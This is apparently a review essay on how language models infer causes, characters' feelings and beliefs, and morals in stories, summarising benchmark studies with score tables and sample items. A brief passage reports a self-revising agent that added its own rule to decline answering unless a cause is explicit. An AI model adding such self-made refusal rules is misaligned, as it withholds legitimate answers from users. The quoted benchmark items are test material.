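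*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) comes closer to Mara's case. Each of its stories ends with a surprising event that has two possible causes, and the model has to say what caused it. People are more likely to choose the first possible cause if the verb presents it as still going on ("Mara was running a bath") than as finished ("Mara ran a bath"). When it was finished, models consistently named it less often than people did. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since either cause is possible.

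Two other results suggest that models relied on familiar links between events. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) swapped the cause and effect in pairs of events, and models still judged about half of the reversed pairs to be causal. Some of those answers may be right, because the pairs came without a story and some causes run both ways, as with debt and stress. Chi and colleagues wrote questions about news published after 1 January 2024, later than the training data of the four models they tested. All four did much worse on these than on older causal questions, and Claude 3 Opus got less than 70% on the hardest single-answer version. The researchers attribute the drop to the unfamiliar material, but they also deliberately included misleading causes in that version, which would lower scores on familiar material too.

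### When the story leaves out the cause

Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, compared people and models without asking them about causes during the story. The study relied on scripts, people's general knowledge of how everyday activities usually go. Someone who knows the script for baking a cake doesn't need to be told that the baker bought decorations before putting them on. A 1979 experiment had already shown that people who read a story based on a script later "remember" typical events the story never mentioned.

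The researchers wrote 21 stories about everyday activities, each in three versions. In one story, a baker adds star-shaped sprinkles to a cake. Earlier, the story says she got cake decorations, says she had none, or doesn't mention them. On average, about 74 words separate the two events. The researchers timed 251 people as they read the stories in chunks. People read the later event roughly 20% more slowly when the story had ruled out its cause. Leaving the cause out made no detectable difference, apparently because readers inferred it without taking extra time.

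For the models, Hong and colleagues used surprisal, which measures how improbable a model finds a word after the text before it:

surprisal(*w*) = −log P(*w* | preceding text)

Readers tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal, so surprisal is a rough substitute for reading time. Most of the smaller models showed no reliable difference in surprisal between the version that stated the cause and the one that ruled it out. Larger models, including several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, assigned higher surprisal to the later event when the story had ruled out its cause, matching the pattern in people. But the researchers tested so many models that some would have shown this pattern by chance, and they say that under a stricter analysis almost none would still show it except one version of GPT-3.5.

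None of the models handled the missing cause as people did. The researchers ran this comparison on seven models that had detected the contradiction, and for all seven the later event had significantly higher surprisal when the story left out the cause than when it stated it. For GPT-3, the average surprisal of the sprinkles was 20.3 after the stated cause, 27.9 after no cause and 28.0 after the ruled-out cause, so not mentioning the decorations raised surprisal about as much as saying there were none.

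Hong and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't make good use of scripts. They also suggest that the ruled-out version may have had an unfair advantage, because the words "cake decorations" make sprinkles more likely even in a sentence that says there aren't any. Another problem with the measure is that a mention of decorations makes sprinkles easier to predict even for someone who knows the script perfectly. A model could find the sprinkles hard to predict and still easily explain where they came from.

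No replication with newer models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues could not test ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI did not give access to their word probabilities at the time. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses surprisal to compare models with readers of short Dutch stories, but it concerns the words "again" and "too" rather than missing causes.

### Stories with one contradiction

If readers build a causal chain as they go, they should notice an event that doesn't fit. Psychologists have tested this with a story about a vegetarian who orders a hamburger, and people read more slowly when they reach the order. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18 pairs of stories from this research and seven new pairs written with Claude's help. In one pair, Mary is a strict vegetarian in one version and never worries about her diet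 in the other. Both versions then continue in the same way, and Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries.

The researchers tested six open models in three ways. They measured how improbable each model found the critical sentence, which was higher for the contradictory version in every model. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to tell the two versions apart from the numbers inside the model as it processes the text. Finally, they asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. The table shows how often each method told the versions apart, where chance is 50%:

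| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 74% |

The models' internal states contained more information about the contradiction than their answers did. Llama 3.1 70B was the best at rating the stories, averaging 6.5 for coherent ones and 4.6 for contradictory ones. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 6.63 and 6.61, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% in the table. Asking for a true or false answer instead didn't help. The last two models in the table reason in writing before they answer, but they sometimes found contradictions that weren't there. For example, one described a character's extra workouts before and after his walks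 as odd.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe over the ratings, because the researchers specified where to apply the probe. The figures are also rough, because a score of 80% on 50 stories has a margin of error of about 11 points.

In a third version of the stories, Mary's acquaintance Joan has overheard people talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary, so the cheeseburger is surprising but contradicts nothing. Probes for distinguishing this version from the contradictory one were right only 41% to 64% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% for the original pairs. The models may therefore have encoded that the cheeseburger was unexpected without encoding that it contradicted the story.

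The models were also more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than to behaviour that clashes with a character's traits. De Langis and colleagues suspect that models can draw on general knowledge about deserts but can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. They add that people show no such difference, because average reading times for the critical sentences were similar for the two types (1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds). But those averages don't show how much the contradiction itself slowed readers in each type, so they are weak evidence that people are equally sensitive to both.

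### Plot holes

Contradictions are harder to find in a whole story than in a short one written around a single critical sentence. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested models on plot holes of one type, continuity errors. If *F* is everything that is true in a story, a statement *φ* in it is a continuity error when the rest of the story implies the opposite:

*F* without *φ* ⇒ not *φ*

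A famous example is Dr Watson's war wound, which Conan Doyle puts in different parts of Watson's body. In practice, readers also need common sense to derive the contradiction, so Ahuja and colleagues extend the definition to allow for this.

The FlawedFictions benchmark has 207 stories with plot holes and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. To make the plot holes, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract a fact from the first act of an old story and GPT-4-turbo to rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and the researchers kept the 70% that most of the checkers accepted. A second set has 200 fairy tales of about 2,700 words.

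Models first had to label a story as having a plot hole or not. For a second score, they also had to identify at least one sentence containing the error and one that the error contradicted. A program that always answers "no plot hole" gets about half marks on both.

| Reader | Short stories: verdict | Short stories: verdict and place | Long stories: verdict | Long stories: verdict and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
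| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.67 | 56% | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 70% | 0.65 | 61% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 0.58 | 56% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 0.38 | 53% | 0.16 |
| Always "no plot hole" | 50% | 0.50 | 51% | 0.51 |
| People | 76% | 0.68 | – | – |

The best model matched people on the short stories, although the human baseline comes from only nine English students and 50 stories. Every model performed very poorly on the longer tales. More reasoning didn't help much. At high effort, o3-mini wrote at least five times as much reasoning as at low effort, but its second score fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

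People missed more of the plot holes than models did but raised fewer false alarms, usually because they had overlooked a detail. In one false alarm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged a contradiction when a character says he will not try any suit more than once and then tries several suits.

Models also introduce plot holes when they write. Ahuja and colleagues describe a tale in which a dragon sleeps for a year, its brothers wake it, and it chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep. The researchers' best detector flagged continuity errors in 31% of the original tales and 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the model with the lowest rate. The detector is right only about three times in four, so the difference between the two rates is more reliable than either rate.

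Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, used the benchmark to train models by rewarding right answers, and the models' performance rose from only slightly above chance. Part of the earlier weakness may therefore have been due to a lack of training on this kind of task.

### Goals and motives

Very few tests measure inferences about goals separately from inferences about causes. FairytaleQA, for example, puts a question about what a character wanted in the same category as one about why a bridge fell down. Errors on FlawedFictions offer some indirect evidence about goals, because models often misread characters' motives, reporting an inconsistency when a villain pretended to be kind or a character was bluffing. To avoid that mistake, a reader has to infer a goal that explains the behaviour.

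*Lost in Stories* (2026) examines contradictions in long stories written by models. In one type of error it covers, a character struggles with a problem that an ability from earlier in the story would easily solve. Noticing this error also depends on working out what the character is trying to do.

*MultivationBench* (2026) tests motives directly, using sequences of questions about stories that combine text with other media. The questions draw on lists of basic human needs or desires proposed by the psychologists Abraham Maslow and Steven Reiss. Models did reasonably well on individual questions, but the best one answered every question about a story correctly in only 0.80% of stories. This measure is very strict. If a story had 20 questions and a model had an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would get all 20 right for only about 1% of stories. The result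 shows that models rarely follow a character's motives through a whole story without a mistake, but it gives little indication of how often they make mistakes.

### What newer models still get wrong

The newest evidence concerns the order of events, which a reader needs to get right before working out causes. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 stories that mostly place events relative to one another, not by date. They asked five models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to say how every pair of events in a story was related in time, choosing from 13 relations such as "before", "during" and "overlaps".

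Flashbacks still led to errors. The models received a list of the events along with the story. When both the story and the list put the later event first, DeepSeek's accuracy on before-and-after questions was 74%, compared with 91% or more otherwise, and GPT-6-Luna's fell to 71%. When only one of them did, accuracy dropped little for either model. Longer stories were also harder. Across all 13 relations, DeepSeek's accuracy was 82% on stories with at most 15 events and 69% on those with more than 40, while GPT-6-Luna's was 80% and 59%.

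These percentages cover only the pairs that the models answered in a usable form. The models had to write out large grids of symbols, and one extra symbol made a whole row unreadable. There is no human baseline, and the researchers consider some of their labels unreliable. The models were probably not the strongest of their generation, as the experiment cost less than nine dollars. Still, reversed order and length, two difficulties Yamin and colleagues found in GPT-4o, were lowering scores in October 2026. The study didn't test conflicts with general knowledge. There seem to be no published FlawedFictions scores for models released in 2026.

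*Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026) describes a model that confused order with cause. The model was revising its own instructions for answering questions about past conversations. After it added an instruction to list events in chronological order, it sometimes treated an earlier event as the cause of a later one. It then added a rule to name a cause only when the conversation explicitly connected it to the effect, and otherwise to decline to answer. The rule is sensible for records of what people said, but a model that followed it when reading Mara's story could not say why she put the plate away.

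## Can models infer what characters feel and know?

Most fiction, like Mara's story, leaves readers to infer characters' feelings from what happens to them and what they do about it. Knowing the event isn't enough, because the same event can affect people differently, as when a football result delights one town and depresses another.

Psychologists explain the difference with appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion follows from how a person judges an event, not from the event itself. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, turned the five judgements that most versions of the theory share into questions. Mara would probably answer them like this:

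| Judgement | Question | Mara's probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How much did it matter? | A lot, since she had laid the table and lit candles |
| Certainty | Did things go as expected? | No, she expected company |
| Congruence | Did it help or hurt? | It hurt |
| Control | Did she feel in control? | Only over whether to answer the phone |
| Accountability | Who was responsible? | The guest |

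If one answer changes, the emotion usually changes too. If a cancelled train had kept the guest away, Mara would have nobody to blame and would probably be disappointed instead of angry. If she had put the wrong date on the invitation, she would be embarrassed. A reader who infers that she is hurt has therefore inferred what she wanted, expected and believed. A model might skip those inferences if it has simply learned that people whose guests don't come tend to be sad.

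### Real events and the people who lived through them

To find out whether models make the smaller inferences, Sun and colleagues collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, averaging 95 tokens, from people in Britain and the United States. Each narrator answered the five questions in their own words and rated 22 more specific statements (such as "Someone else is responsible for this situation") from 1 to 5. They also picked any number of emotions from ten positive and ten negative groups, and rated how strong their positive and negative feelings were. The narrators' own answers serve as the answer key for each step from situation to reasoning to ratings to emotions.

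For 500 of the accounts, five other people read only the text and answered the same questions as if they were the narrator. These observers did the same task as the models, so their answers serve as the human baseline. They were often wrong about how the narrator felt.

The accounts only partly test inference, because many of them name the emotion. GPT-4o interviewed the narrators, asking among other things how the situation had left them feeling, and assembled their replies into a story, which they could correct. A man whose team lost a big game, for example, writes that he felt "upset and frustrated". In such cases, choosing "angry, frustrated, annoyed" from the list is close to answering a literal question. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the narrators' wording as little as possible, but acknowledge that it may have added details.

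They tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two small general-purpose models, and two that other researchers had trained further on counselling or emotion data. The table shows how well each one's choice of emotions matched the narrator's, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Reader | Positive, Example-F1 | Positive, Micro-F1 | Negative, Example-F1 | Negative, Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.615 | 0.525 | 0.564 | 0.543 |
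| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.490 | 0.535 | 0.639 | 0.621 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.556 | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.614 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.617 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.450 | 0.463 | 0.601 | 0.578 |
| PsyLLM | 0.441 | 0.451 | 0.593 | 0.570 |
| EmoLLaMa 13B | 0.224 | 0.383 | 0.532 | 0.522 |

Every model except EmoLLaMa scored higher than the observers on negative emotions on every metric. On positive emotions, Claude scored far below the observers on Example-F1 and slightly above them on Micro-F1.

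### Two ways to score a list of emotions

Both scores compare two lists. Suppose that for one story the narrator chose *N* emotions, the model chose *M*, and *T* appear on both lists. Then:

- F1 for one story = 2*T* / (*N* + *M*)
- Example-F1 = the average of this value over all stories
- Micro-F1 = 2Σ*T* / (Σ*N* + Σ*M*), with the sums taken over all stories first

Example-F1 gives every story the same weight, while Micro-F1 gives each chosen emotion the same weight. If one narrator chose only "hopeful" where the model chose only "grateful", and another chose the same five emotions as the model, the stories score 0 and 1, so Example-F1 is 0.5. Micro-F1 is 10/12, or 0.83, because the story with five emotions counts for more.

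Sun and colleagues conclude that models are weak at recognizing positive emotions, and attribute the low Example-F1 to an imbalance between choosing too many emotions and too few. In their detailed results, Claude chose the group "love, closeness, trust" about 1.7 times as often as the narrators did, and "sympathy, concern, compassion" about 2.8 times as often, but it missed hope in more than half of the narrators who felt it. More than half of all the narrators reported no positive emotion. If Example-F1 treats two empty lists as a perfect match, wrongly choosing "sympathy" for one of these narrators lowers the story's score from 1 to 0 but hardly affects Micro-F1. That could explain why the two scores conflict. On this evidence, Claude is about as good as a human stranger at recognizing which positive emotions people feel, but worse at recognizing when they feel none.

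### What happened when models explained the emotion first

On the 22 ratings, Claude and GPT-5.2 were closer to the narrators than the observers were, with typical errors of 0.357 and 0.365 against 0.389. Models did worst on certainty, control and accountability, and the observers had the same difficulty. Their error was 0.22 on whether the event mattered to the narrator and 0.41 on whether the narrator felt in control. Sun and colleagues compare the models' weakness with child development, since children understand control and accountability later than relevance, but strangers may simply find it hard to tell from a short story how much control someone felt.

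The models' written answers to the five questions are harder to judge. Two evaluators compared them with the narrators' answers for 100 stories. They judged Claude's answers consistent with the narrator's 57% of the time and a human observer's 45% of the time, but picked the observer's answer as the best slightly more often. The evaluators agreed with each other only a little more often than expected by chance (kappa was 0.25 for consistency and 0.10 for the best answer), so neither result is reliable.

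The example answers show fairly clearly that Claude can exaggerate a narrator's feelings. The man whose team had lost explained that he had no control because he was only watching from home, and Claude added that he felt "completely powerless". Another narrator, whose wife had finally received a promising diagnosis for her pain, reported that things went more or less as expected, while Claude described tears that caught him off guard and a relief he hadn't dared to hope for. Claude did better when a friend's 96-year-old mother had died. The narrator felt that the death hadn't really hurt him, and Claude inferred this correctly, while the observer assumed that it had.

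Exaggeration of this kind may explain why the models' reasoning often made their later answers worse. When the researchers added the narrator's own reasoning to the story, all six models predicted the ratings more accurately. When they added the model's reasoning instead, most models' rating errors grew, and Example-F1 for negative emotions fell for all six. GPT-5.2 fell furthest, from 0.630 to about 0.53, below the observers' score. The effect on positive emotions was mixed. In related work on causes, Yamin and colleagues found that writing out a causal graph helped GPT-4o, but not when it then answered from the story and the graph together. Sun and colleagues ran the models with their built-in reasoning mode switched off, because it had made no significant difference in a pilot.

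They also checked whether the models' answers depended on the appraisals. Where a narrator and an observer had rated the same statement on opposite sides of the midpoint, they replaced the narrator's reasoning with the observer's. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen mostly changed their ratings in the same direction as the people. Llama did so less, although it had beaten the observers at labelling negative emotions, and EmoLLaMa's ratings hardly changed. A model can therefore choose the right emotion even if its answers depend little on the judgements that are supposed to produce that emotion, although probes have found traces of appraisals inside models.

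### Five readers, one story, different feelings

Observers often disagreed about what the narrator felt, and a model that understood the stories well might be expected to predict where. Sun and colleagues tested this on the four smaller models by asking for the same ratings repeatedly, with some randomness, and comparing how much the ratings varied with how much those of the five observers did. The models identified the statement that observers disagreed about most in only 3% to 5% of stories, about the same as picking one of the 22 statements at random (4.5%).

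Describing an observer's age, background and personality to the model did not consistently help. Giving it the observer's reasoning brought its ratings closer to the human ones, but the model still predicted the pattern of disagreement poorly. Five observers give only a rough idea of how much people disagree about a story, so even a perfect model would not get a perfect score. The test did not include GPT-5.2 or Claude.

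Recognizing an emotion is also a different skill from responding to it. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, recognized emotions well on a test of 480 expert-written items but did not consistently do well in the interactive part.

### Characters who don't say what they feel

Hemingway's short story "The End of Something" is closer to Mara's case. A couple argue and break up, and the reader has to infer what they feel from how they behave. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) used the story in EPITOME, a set of six tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. They mainly tested a 2022 version of GPT-3. They avoided models trained on human feedback because they wanted to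 know how much theory of mind a system could learn from text alone.

GPT-3 and 227 people answered eight questions about the mental states of characters in a story, and raters scored the answers without knowing that a model had written some of them. GPT-3 scored 62% and the people averaged 46%, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT-3 also answered every factual question correctly. The 55 people who did the same averaged 57% on the mental-state questions, so GPT-3 was probably no better than careful human readers at inferring what characters feel. Eight questions about one story are a small sample. Critics have written about the story for decades, but the researchers looked for signs that GPT-3 had seen the test materials in training and found none.

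Beliefs were harder for GPT-3. In the classic false-belief task, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, sometimes while the first is away. The reader then completes a sentence such as "X thinks the book is in the", which requires keeping the character's belief separate from the truth. Across 192 versions, GPT-3 gave the right place a higher probability than the wrong one 74% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time. The human figure excludes 513 of the original 1,156 participants, who failed a check on whether they had followed the story. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such checks may inflate the human baseline.

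Two other tests from the set bear on what characters know:

- In "recursive mindreading", beliefs are nested, as in "Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw...". People stayed above chance at seven levels. GPT-3 fell to chance after the fifth, but not on similar questions about family ties and other chains without beliefs in them.
- In another test, someone remarks that it is cold, and the reader decides whether this is a request to turn on the heater. If the speaker knows the heater is broken, it probably isn't. People took this into account, though they scored only about 62%. GPT-3 took every remark as a request.

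These results are now mostly outdated. Newer models do much better on questions about simple false beliefs, but they still have difficulty with stories that were not written to a formula.

### Whole lives instead of short scenes

Most theory-of-mind tests use characters with no past, whereas a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* comes to a conversation between Elizabeth and Darcy already knowing why she distrusts him. *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CharToM-QA, a set of 1,035 questions about characters from 20 classic novels. The questions cover what characters believe (201), intend (220), feel (463) and desire (151).

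The answers come from notes that ordinary readers attached to passages in reading apps. Four annotators with a background in literature picked out the part of each note that described a character's state of mind. GPT-4o turned that part into a full statement and proposed questions that the statement would answer, and the annotators chose the best one. GPT-4o also wrote three wrong answers for the multiple-choice version.

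Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate answered 150 of the questions. For each question, one of them had read the novel and another had not. All eight served in both groups, with different books. They answered first from a short passage, then could change their answer after reading about 2,000 tokens of the surrounding text. The models answered the same questions with each length of text. "Indirect" questions are the 104 whose answers do not appear in the passage in any form. Random guessing would get 25% right.

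| Reader | Short passage | Longer passage | Longer passage, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the novel | 59.3% | 62.0% | 60.6% |
| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% | 37.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% | 40.2% |

People who had read the novel scored 18 points higher than those who hadn't when given the short passage, and 13 points higher when given the longer one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that understanding a character depends heavily on knowing the character's history, and the results for indirect questions fit this conclusion particularly well. Even with only the short passage, the models did better than people who had never read the book, perhaps because the novels were in their training data.

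The longer passage helped people but not models. This may be partly because people saw each question twice, while the models started afresh. On the complete set of 1,035 questions, the extra text made little difference to the models. With the longer passage, GPT-4o's English scores were between 51% and 55% for all four states of mind, so emotions were about as hard as beliefs.

People with advanced degrees who had read the novel scored only 62%, which is surprisingly low. Some of the answers in the key are probably just one reader's opinion. Two annotators checked 100 of the notes and judged 80 accurate, 13 open to interpretation and 7 wrong. The wrong options also put models at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o based some of them on mistakes that models had made when answering without options. When GPT-4o itself answered without options, its answers covered 35% to 53% of the points in the key.

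### Facts the character has no way of knowing

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer model's scores on several older tests. GPT-5.4 got 90% on short, formulaic stories about the location of an object, and 65% on the belief questions from CharToM-QA, several points above GPT-4o. The researchers suspected that the older tests contained too many clues. A question such as "Where does Sally think the milk is?" prompts the model to think about Sally's knowledge, and a story in which someone moves an object practically supplies the two possible answers.

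The researchers therefore asked what a character will do next. In one of their stories, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside someone who is bleeding and barely conscious. Rufus hasn't brought the stick back, and Mark calls him. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911 for the injured person. The correct answer is that he will look for Rufus, because he can't know about the person. The 500 stories average 93 words, and the researchers shortened them from stories that people had published online.

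In a second test of 1,000 stories of about 600 words, the model had to say whether a character acts on knowledge they couldn't have. Half of the stories contain such an error, which makes this a narrower version of the plot-hole test in FlawedFictions. Chance level is 50% on both tests:

| Reader | Next action | Sound or faulty story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 58% | 58% |
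| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 61% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 68% |
| People | 92% | 76% |

Most of the open models were close to chance on the first test. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer barely helped (57% at low effort and 58% at high), and removing the answer options didn't help much either. The human baseline comes from only two people, who answered 50 questions for each test, but the small sample can't explain a gap of 23 points on the first test. On the second test, the overall scores don't show that models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o accepted almost every story and caught only 10% of the faulty ones, while Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the faulty stories but accepted only 28% of the sound ones.

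When the instructions told the models to pay attention to what each character knows, their accuracy on the next-action test rose by an average of 14.8 points, and the best model reached 85%. Most of the models could often work out what Mark knows, but did not do so unless told to. This looks like the difference between inferences that readers draw unprompted and those they draw when asked. Yang and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that models do not understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge, but a model that lacked this understanding would not benefit much from a reminder to use it.

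The scores may also be low because stories rarely mention an injured stranger without a reason, so a model might predict that Mark will find the person. The human readers had the same instructions and were not misled, so this would still be a difference between models and people, though not necessarily in how well they understand what characters know.

### Right answers, wrong beliefs

A model can also get the final question right while confusing what the characters know. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, asked nine models to list what each character in 895 short stories believes. They then gave those nine and GPT-5 a finished list of beliefs to classify in seven ways. One was whether a belief is private to one character, shared by some or known to everybody. Models were right about this 56% to 75% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 67%, although Gemini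 answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but had still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent.

The two skills don't always go together. Gemma 3 27B was second best at listing beliefs but the worst of nine models at answering the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged whether a model's list matched them, so the exact scores depend heavily on the method. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, every score for listing beliefs rose by 14 to 19 points, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

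A good score on a theory-of-mind test may not require any reasoning about minds. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes converting each story into a formal record of who was where and what changed, then testing models with that record in front of them. If they then get nearly everything right, the test mostly measured accurate reading and keeping track of events. Mark's story would be a useful case for this check, because a complete record would show that he was never near the injured person, but a model would still have to infer that this matters.

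## Can models find the theme or moral of a story?

"What is the story about?" is the hardest of the four questions about Mara to turn into a test item. A reader needs only one sentence and some knowledge of dinners to work out which plate she put back, but the theme depends on the whole story, including its ending. If Mara had snatched up the phone on the first ring, the story would be about forgiveness, even with the same table, candles and plate. A theme also has no single correct wording. "Giving up on someone" and "keeping your self-respect" both fit the story.

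A moral is a theme stated as a lesson, and readers disagree about morals too. In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders*, point out that one reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded and another that people with plenty should share. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages and had three readers per language write a moral for each story. They then compared the 588 morals using embeddings, where a similarity of 1 means identical. Morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 when the readers' languages differed, and a shared language raised this by only 0.011. By this rough measure, readers who share a language disagree about a story's moral almost as much as readers who don't.

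*A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (Guan, Liu and Huang, 2022) lists three difficulties in connecting a plot to its moral. A program has to know about abstract concepts, work out how the events are related, and judge which behaviour the story approves of. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, for example, the moral depends on whether the ant's refusal to share its food is prudent or mean.

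### Five morals for each fable

Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) built *MORABLES*, the most detailed test of this ability, from 709 fables and short stories. The stories average 133 words, and most come from Aesop and his imitators. The moral in the answer key comes from the original author, a translator or a later editor, so it may have been written long after the fable. For example, Aesop gave no moral for "The Wolf and the Raven", and Roger L'Estrange added one in 1692.

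The model picks the moral from five options. In one fable, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who removes it. A crane does so, and when she asks for her reward, the wolf tells her to be grateful that she got her head back. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." Each distractor is meant to catch a different shortcut. The researchers don't say which option is which in this example, but the wording makes it fairly clear:

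| Distractor | How the researchers made it | Shortcut it should catch | Probable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar characters | They took the moral of another fable with similar characters | Matching animals to morals | "There is nothing more valuable than liberty" |
| Inserted traits | They took another fable's moral and added adjectives that describe these characters | Matching words | "ungrateful dissension is a brave and slavish thing" |
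| Traits only | GPT-4o wrote a moral from a list of the characters' traits | Ignoring what happens | "Gratitude can turn pain into promise" |
| Opening only | GPT-4o wrote a moral from the first 10% of the sentences | Ignoring how the story ends | "Desperation can turn foes into allies" |

Most fables have only five or six sentences, so the last distractor is usually based on the first sentence. In the wolf's story, that distractor fits the beginning well, but the ending contradicts it.

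The researchers also tried pairing each moral with its opposite, but found this far too easy. GPT-4o chose the real moral 97.6% of the time. It still did so 89.8% of the time without seeing the fable, because usually only the real moral is sensible advice.

Five native English speakers with graduate-level education checked the items, with two answering each one independently. If both missed the intended moral, the researchers reviewed the fable. They replaced a moral or a distractor in 152 fables (21% of the set), sometimes because the old moral reflected outdated values. Modern readers would therefore not always choose the original moral, even when it is attributed to a famous author.

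### Which morals the models chose

Chance level is 20%. The table shows how often some of the eleven models chose each option:

| Model | Right moral | Opening only | Traits only | Similar characters | Inserted traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 10.4% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
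| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 13.1% | 8.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 16.8% | 10.4% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8% | 27.5% | 16.8% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.4% | 29.3% | 20.4% | 4.0% | 8.0% |

The most common mistake was choosing a moral that fits only the opening of the fable. This accounted for about half of GPT-4o's errors, and Mistral 7B chose these morals slightly more often than the correct ones. Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on how a story begins. That is plausible, but these morals may instead be the most convincing of the four wrong answers, because they were the only ones whose writer had seen any of the fable's text.

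They also conclude that a model's size matters more than its ability to reason before answering. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only two reasoning models and ran each one once. DeepSeek R1 also beat its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3, by more than six points.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports the newest MORABLES result, 56.5% for Google's Gemma-4 4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. The small models in the 2025 study scored 28% to 47%, so small models seem to have improved, though the two studies used different settings. No scores for the largest models of 2026 seem to have been published.

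### When the right moral is missing

In one variant of the test, Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 30.1%, still the highest of the eleven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 17.3% and Llama 3.3 70B to 12.5%, both below chance.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The distractors are sensible morals even though they don't suit the fable, and training with human feedback may have taught models to go along with whatever a user proposes. A third possibility is that the models took the question as asking for the best of the options. It is hard to be sure that an imperfect answer is wrong when the question is about a moral rather than arithmetic.

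Another variant shows the model one moral at a time and asks whether it is the moral of the fable, true or false. Four of every five statements are false, so a program that always answered "false" would score 80%. Most models scored between 74% and 83%, and only four of the eleven beat that program. Precision and recall are more informative than this score, since the same program would have a recall of zero. GPT-4o accepted 91.6% of the right morals (its recall), but only 51.8% of the morals it accepted were right (its precision). It accepted about 649 of the 709 right morals and about 604 of the 2,836 wrong ones, or almost two morals per fable on average. Mistral 7B called 88% of all statements true.

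Poor reading may not explain all 604. If several morals can be defensible, a careful person might also accept more than one, and there are no human results on the true/false version for comparison.

### What the 20% of self-contradictions means

The abstract of MORABLES says that the best models refute their own answers "in roughly 20% of cases". The 20% is a share of the fables for which a model wrongly picked a moral in the "none of the other options" version, not of all the fables. The researchers counted a contradiction if the model had called that same moral false when shown it alone.

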